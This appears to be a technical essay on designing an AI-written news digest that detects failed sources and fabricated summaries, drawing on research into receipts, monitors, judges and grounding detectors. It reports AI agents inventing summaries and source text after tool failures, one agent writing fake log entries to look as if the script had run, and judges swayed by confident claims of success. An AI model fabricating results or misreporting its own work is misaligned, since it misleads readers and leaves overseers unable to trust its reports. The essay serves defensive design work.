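A null value doesn't explain why it is null, so when a whole source is missing, its entry should also give the reason. For the business site, the entry would have the state FAILED, the reason "consent page" and a null summary. The script should fill in this entry rather than the model, because many of the models in Usman's tests invented a value even when the form offered an alternative.

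When text does reach the model, a developer can make the model choose a status before it writes the summary, as with the one-line status declaration. OpenAI's service produces fields in the order of the schema, so the status field should come before the summary. Anthropic's service puts required fields before optional ones, so the status field should also be required there. Anthropic warns that the model may change the capitalisation of a fixed value. A script that recognises only "PARTIAL" could miss "Partial" and send the item without its warning.

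The number of stories must also be able to vary. Roy's prompt always asked for five news events, but the prompt in this design asks for one item per article supplied, which meant three on Thursday. A schema with a minimum of five would require two more items than there were articles. OpenAI supports both a minimum and a maximum for lists, except in fine-tuned models, so the script can set the maximum to the number of articles that arrived. Anthropic supports only a minimum of zero or one and no maximum, so its schema can't require five stories or limit the list to three, and the script has to count the items itself.

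A fixed format can also break after the article has arrived. If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, Anthropic's service returns code 200 and text that may not match the schema. A reply that reaches its length limit may stop partway through a field. In both cases, a separate label gives the reason the model stopped, and the script should check it before using the reply. To be honest with the reader, the digest should then print "We have the article but no summary", followed by the link.

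### A quiet day and a broken feed

On that Thursday, the press office had published nothing since Tuesday and the broadcaster's feed had timed out. Neither supplied any text, but they call for different responses. The reader needs to do nothing more about the press office, but anyone who depends on the broadcaster should check its website, and the developer may need to repair something.

The script can usually tell a quiet day from a failed fetch, because a feed normally lists older articles even when there is nothing new. If the list contains only old entries, that is evidence that the script reached the feed. If the list is empty, the script marks the source as FAILED. This rule reports a false failure when a publisher removes old entries every night and has not yet posted new ones. It also misses the problem when a publisher's software stops updating the feed, since the frozen list looks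 the same as a quiet week.

A web search is harder to judge than a feed. Pan, in *No Results Is Not Absence*, the essay with the customer whose order was ninety seconds too new, lists four causes of an empty result besides a true absence. The tool may have searched the wrong collection, received a malformed query, used an out-of-date index or hidden records that the user had no permission to see. He proposes that a search tool return the following with its results:

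- the collection it searched and the period covered
- the query it actually ran
- how far its index lags behind the original records
- whether it withheld anything because of permissions
- whether it searched everything or stopped early

Those details let the digest limit its claim to what the tool checked. On Thursday morning, "Nothing new from the press office since Tuesday" was true, but "No council news" would have been false, because the council had passed its budget the night before and only the local newspaper had reported it.

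Pan argues that the remedy has to be in the tool, because instructions to be careful about negative claims won't stay effective through a long task. He offers no experiment to support this, and the results for the status declaration suggest that a prompt can help a great deal when a payload is visibly unusable. But he is probably right about empty search results, since no instruction lets a model know which archive the tool left out.

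If no email arrives, the reader cannot tell whether it was a quiet day, all five feeds broke, the script crashed or the email went to spam. The digest should therefore go out every morning, even if it contains only "Nothing new from any of our five sources, all checked at 6:58." A missing email then always indicates a fault, but a busy reader may take days to notice that it did not come.

An alert for missed runs covers that gap. When the script finishes, it contacts a separate monitoring service, which notifies the developer if it has received no signal by 7:15. The service has to run on another machine, because a computer that has lost power can't send an alert. The script must also contact the service directly, not through the model. In Miller's case the digests kept arriving although the script never ran, so checking the script would have raised an alert on the first morning, but checking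 the emails would not.

An unusually low article count can reveal a frozen feed. If a feed publishes an average of λ articles a day, independently of one another, the chance of a day with none is e<sup>−λ</sup>. For a newspaper with eight articles a day, this is about 0.03%, so a single empty day justifies an alert. A press office that publishes every other day on average has nothing new on about 61% of days, and the chance of an unbroken gap falls below one in a thousand only when the gap reaches 14 days. Real publishers publish less at weekends and in August, so a developer would need to adjust these limits. A sudden jump in the count also justifies an alert, because a search may have ignored its region filter and returned the whole country's news.

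### Three weeks with one bad source

Small error rates add up in a daily digest. Suppose one source a day arrives unusable and the script passes it to the model without flagging the failure. If the chance of a false item is p each time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false item in 21 days is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>21</sup>.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* found a 14.10% fabrication rate under an ordinary company prompt, which makes the chance of at least one false item about 96%. The rate was 0.87% after the researchers added the status line, which lowers that chance to about 17% and the expected number of false items from about three to 0.2.

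These figures are only illustrative. The rates come from questions about invented company records, and a few of the false items would be visibly garbled. The study's 95% intervals for the two rates are also wide, corresponding to about 83–99% without the status line and 3–30% with it.

Independence is also doubtful, because a feed that returns a consent page on Monday will probably return the same one on Tuesday, and the model may well handle it the same way. In the extreme case, where every day repeats the first, the chance of at least one false item is only 14.10%, but a reader who gets one gets 21. The expected total is the same as with independent days.

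Checks that remove bad pages before they reach the model reduce the risk further. If these checks caught 90% of bad pages, the model would face an unusable source about once in ten days, and the chance of a false item in three weeks would fall from 96% to about 26% without the status line, or to about 2% with it. The 2% figure is probably too optimistic, because the bad pages that pass the checks will be the ones that look most like articles, and the model is likely to misjudge those too.

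### What the design costs

Every check will sometimes reject a good article. If the feeds deliver ten usable articles a day and the checks wrongly reject 2% of them, the reader loses a summary about once every five days. The loss is fairly small in this digest, because the headline and link still appear. A false error does more harm in an agent, which may make several more calls looking for a replacement or drop the story. A developer can keep the rejected pages and read them after a week or two to find out which check is too strict.

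Digests also get shorter. Thursday's had three stories from five sources, and some mornings' digests will have no stories. A company that judges its digest by the number of stories or by reading time will be tempted to loosen the checks. It would do better to add feeds, or to have the script look for another outlet's report when it can't open an article. Both bring in real text, but another outlet may describe the event differently, so the digest then has to name the outlet it used.

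Readers can start to ignore failure lines that appear too often. If each of five feeds fails independently on 5% of mornings, the digest will carry at least one failure line on about 23% of mornings. A publisher that permanently blocks the script adds the same line every day, and readers will soon stop looking at that part of the email. The developer should replace that publisher's feed, or remove it and tell the readers once.

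Alerts to the developer can be less frequent than the digest's notices of missing sources. A reasonable rule is to send an alert when a feed has failed three mornings in a row, or when several feeds fail together, which suggests a fault in the script or its connection. Under this rule, an outage in a single feed can last two full days before anyone starts to repair it, and during that time the line at the bottom of the email is the only notice that the source is missing.

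## Checking a summary against what was retrieved

The morning digest's checks keep unusable pages away from the model, but they run before it writes the summary. Even with a complete article, a model can invent a quotation or change a figure. To catch this, the script has to keep the text it retrieved and compare the finished summary with it.

### What the record has to hold

A provenance record is only reliable if the model can't write to it. Miller's agent produced log entries along with its invented digests, so it looked from the log as if the script had run.

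Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes that the software around the model issue a receipt for every tool call. The receipt lists the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as prices or senders' names. It also includes hashes of the request and the raw reply. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge a receipt.

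A home-made digest can probably do without signatures if it keeps the record in a file that the model has no permission to change. The stored text matters more. A hash can show that nobody has altered a copy of an article, but it can't show what the article said, and newspapers often rewrite stories during the day. For each article, the record should therefore hold:

- the address the script requested and the address of the page it received
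- the time, the status code and whether the text was complete
- the text exactly as the model received it
- the summary, with the passage that supports each claim

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix-up in which a citation and a log are both genuine but don't belong together. For example, a digest could cite Wednesday's report for a claim the model took from Tuesday's preview of the vote. The script fetched both pages, so the digest would pass a check that only looks for the cited page in the log. Linking claims to passages guards against this, and the paper's design ties each claim to an exact passage in a particular version of the source.

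The simplest use of the record is to confirm that a fetch took place. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found that checking the answer can't replace this. At the chip maker Infineon, where they work, agents extract values from component datasheets. During development, a Qwen model gave the right value for every test claim without opening a single datasheet, and it invented source text to go with the values. A setting that enforced the answer's format had blocked the token that begins a tool call. The accuracy check counted these answers as successes, and nobody noticed the fault until someone read the log of tool calls.

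Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that flag a correct answer if the log lacks certain calls, such as calls to navigate the datasheet. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions and caught all 50 planted faults. Catching the faults was guaranteed, because the researchers created them by withholding the tools that the rules check for. The rules can't detect when an agent opens the document and misreads it.

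A news summary guessed from a headline could likewise be accurate and pass a fact-check, but the record would show that the script never fetched the article. WIRED's reporters got the same kind of evidence from their server log, but here the digest's operator has it.

### Four sentences and one false quotation

Suppose the record contains this invented article:

> Councillors approved a £40 million budget by 14 votes to 9 on Wednesday evening. "We have protected the libraries," said the council leader, Priya Shah. Opposition councillors said the plan relied too heavily on reserves. Library opening hours will stay the same.

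The model returns this summary:

> The council passed its £40 million budget by 14 votes to 9. Its leader, Priya Shah, said, "No service will be cut." Opponents warned that the plan would drain the council's savings. Libraries will keep their current hours.

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the script fetch the page? | Look up the address in the record | Yes, at 6:58, with the full text |
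| Does the link lead to the article? | Request it again and compare the page with the record | Yes |
| Do the figures occur in the text? | Search for "£40 million", "14" and "9" | Yes |
| Does the name occur in the text? | Search for "Priya Shah" | Yes |
| Does the quotation occur in the text? | Search for the exact words | No |
| Does the text support the paraphrases? | A model or a person compares each sentence with the article | Libraries, yes; savings, arguable |

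Ordinary code is enough to answer every question except the last. When a quotation fails the check, the script can prompt the model for a corrected version, or remove the sentence and keep the rest of the summary.

Text searches can flag correct details and miss real errors. They raise false alarms if the article has "£40m" and the summary has "£40 million", or if the model has shortened a quotation with an ellipsis. The script can convert common variants to one form before it searches. Missed errors are harder to fix because a search shows only that the words occur in the article. A summary that wrongly says "The council rejected the budget by 14 votes to 9" would pass if the figures were right, and so would a real quotation attributed to the wrong councillor.

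The sentence about savings needs judgement because "drain" is a stronger claim than the opposition's, which was that the plan relied too heavily on reserves. An editor might or might not accept it. Basu acknowledges that receipts may miss a subtly misleading paraphrase.

Basu tested receipts on 1,800 simulated agent responses, two-thirds of which contained an inserted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It caught only 78.4% of invented sources, its lowest rate, because it had to fetch the cited pages again and some sites limit requests or change their pages. News sites do both, so for a digest, comparing citations with the stored record should work better than fetching the pages again.

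Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. The rates for the six types of error average 87%, although the test has equal numbers of each, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Errors that a researcher inserts may also be easier to find than those a model makes.

### A monitor built mostly from code

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested similar checks on agents whose tools were failing. The researchers added a monitor to the same tasks, consisting of some code and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error had appeared, the model reviewed each of the agent's steps and could give advice up to five times per run. When the agent submitted an answer, the monitor checked it as follows:

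1. Code searched everything the tools had returned for the main values in the answer. If none of them appeared, it rejected the answer.
2. If the answer contained no value to search for, the monitor asked the agent to restate its result and then checked again.
3. If the task asked for a total, an average or a count, code recalculated it from the rows the agent had retrieved. It did this before the value search could reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's reply.
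4. In the remaining cases, the model checked whether the answer had drifted to a different question. Its instructions told it not to judge fabrication or arithmetic, and never to reject an honest report that data was unavailable.

A rejection came with an explanation, and the agent could revise its answer once, so a correct answer that was wrongly rejected wasn't necessarily lost.

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without the drift check | Full monitor |
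|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication for all four agents and raised the share of correct answers for three of them. The two Llama models improved most, one from 19% to 39% correct and the other from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often but was correct 5.7 points less often. For a news digest, the drop in fabrication would probably be worth the drop in correct answers.

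The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from checking the final answer. The monitor also advised the agents as they worked, including on which errors were worth a retry, and no version of the monitor did only the final checks. Weak agents may have improved partly because a stronger model was helping them.

With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. An error triggers the monitor's model, but a shortened list doesn't produce one, so the monitor took no action in 224 of these 324 runs. Recalculation doesn't help either, because the agent that reported revenue of $32,000 had added up its half of the rows correctly, and the code would have reached the same total.

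An early version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to the model having to judge whether an answer was correct with no way to find out. The code only had to check something definite, such as whether "32000" occurs in the tool outputs. They don't report overall results for the early version, so the size of the code's advantage is unknown. The model was still useful when given a narrow question, since fabrication fell further when the researchers added the check for drift.

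The value search would be too lenient for news because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears. The council summary would pass because "£40 million" appears, even though the quotation is false. A digest needs a separate check for every figure, name and quotation, which will cause more false alarms.

### Judges that trust a confident ending

Advani found a similar weakness in model judges. Five models read transcripts of customer-service agents and decided whether each agent had completed its task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

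The best score any judge reached with any of the prompts was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, so a lack of information wasn't the main problem. The judges tended to accept confident phrases such as "your refund has been processed" whether or not the refund existed, and were more suspicious of agents that admitted failure.

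In a second benchmark, the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions, with no closing message. The best score was 0.54, and the judges seemed to treat a long list of actions as a sign of success.

Simple classifiers that Advani trained on labelled examples did better, scoring about 0.83 on the transcripts and 0.95 on the lists of actions. But they learned the vocabulary of their subject, and their scores fell to 0.70 or below when they were trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. A classifier for news digests would therefore need its own labelled examples.

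Advani also reports that a classifier found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of all cases, while the best judge found 13%. That comparison exaggerates the gap. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases and nearly half of the judge's. On the judge's set, even a perfect checker that flagged a tenth of the cases could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

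These judges also had a harder task than a model that checks a news summary against the article, because they had to work out whether a database had changed.

### Figures that change in copying

A model can corrupt data while copying it. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), Hoang gave a model real flight-search results and had it present them in three formats: Markdown (plain text with simple formatting), JSON (a common data format), and a schema enforced by the model's service. Across 50 queries per format, 11–13% of the cells were wrong, with no clear difference between the formats. The model changed times, shortened names and dropped rows. A shortened name may be harmless, but a wrong departure time isn't. The schema ensures that a field contains a time but doesn't check whether the time is correct.

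Hoang's remedy is to send the tool's data straight to the user's screen, on a channel separate from the model's text. The model never retypes the data, so it can't introduce copying errors. This method was also 3.8 times faster than having the model write the table in Markdown.

In a follow-up with longer conversations, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) compared two versions of the travel assistant at AwardWise, where Hoang works, over 339 requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version, the model rewrote the list of flights after every request, and 45.7% of its replies were fully correct. In the other, the model only translated the request into filter settings and ordinary code selected the rows, and 92.3% of replies were fully correct. A reply with one missing row scored zero. With partial credit, the scores were 82.7% and 98.2%.

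List length made the biggest difference. When the model rewrote a list of five flights, 83% of its replies were fully correct, compared with only 6% for a list of 100. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled much longer lists but cost about five times as much per request.

A news digest should therefore copy election results, league tables and share prices directly from the source. The morning digest already copies links and dates this way. Copying can't help with the sentences about the council's budget, because the model has to write those itself.

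### How well detectors judge news summaries

For those sentences, a developer can use a grounding detector, a model that checks whether a source supports a claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports results for the leading detectors on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of human-labelled claims. The benchmark's AggreFact-CNN set pairs full-length news articles with multi-sentence summaries. Of the 558 summaries, 57 contain something the article doesn't support.

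The six detectors with the highest overall averages scored only 63.9–67.8% on this set. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound summaries a detector accepts and the share of unsound ones it catches. This average can hide a failure to catch most unsound summaries. One commercial detector scored 67.1% because it accepted 97.4% of the sound summaries, although it caught only 36.8% of the unsound ones.

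GauntletScore, the authors' own product, combines three models. It had the best score on the news set, 76.5%, catching 57.9% of the unsound summaries and accepting 95.0% of the sound ones. Much of its advantage seems to come from reading each summary one sentence at a time. The errors it caught that the weaker detector missed were mostly single wrong details, such as a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. Because the set had only 57 unsound summaries, the true score could be from about 70% to 83%.

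Suppose a digest produces 100 summaries, ten of them unsound. At these rates, the weaker detector would catch about four of the ten and wrongly reject two of the 90 sound ones. GauntletScore would catch about six and wrongly reject four or five. Either detector would leave several unsound summaries in the digest.

Ten in 100 is a plausible starting point. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 figures from the company Vectara, which measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a supplied document. For the latest models from four leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), the rates ran from 6.5% to 19.2%. These rates are approximate because they also came from an automated detector.

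Two other studies help explain why summaries are hard to check. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested detectors that read a second model's internal activity while it processes the text. Their AUROC was lower on summaries (0.77–0.84) than on answers to questions or text written from data. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes that a summary with one altered detail remains fluent and very similar to the article. A measure of overall similarity will therefore miss the error, so the checker has to examine each claim.

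These results concern small errors in summaries of real articles. It should be much easier to catch a completely invented summary by checking it against a blank page.

### Faithful to the wrong text

A grounding check compares the summary with the retrieved text, which may differ from what the newspaper published. A summary of a paywall preview can therefore pass every check and still misrepresent the full article. The record can help only if the script has marked the text as incomplete.

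The retrieved page can also be false. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. It claimed that hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and cited a contest in South Dakota. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wanted to see how easily he could influence what chatbots tell people. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, he had made up these claims, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true.

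A retrieved page supported the chatbots' answers, so the source wasn't missing and the answers weren't fabrications in the sense used here. A provenance record would have shown a successful fetch, a working link and matching names. Basu's receipts have the same limit, since they show whether a claim matches what a tool returned, not whether it is true.

Comparing several sources can expose a false page only after someone has contradicted it. When Gizmodo later asked ChatGPT for real information on the subject, it replied that the claim came mainly from "a single misleading or humorous source". It linked to Germain's post and to later discussion of his experiment. That discussion didn't exist when the chatbots first repeated the story. A morning digest often includes stories that nobody has had time to check.

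A digest that reads five chosen feeds is less exposed to pages like Germain's than a chatbot that searches the whole web. If the script does search the web, it can require a second, independent source for surprising claims, though many news sites copy one another. It can also print each item's source from the record. Readers who saw "Source: Thomas Germain's personal website" under the contest results would have had some reason to doubt them.
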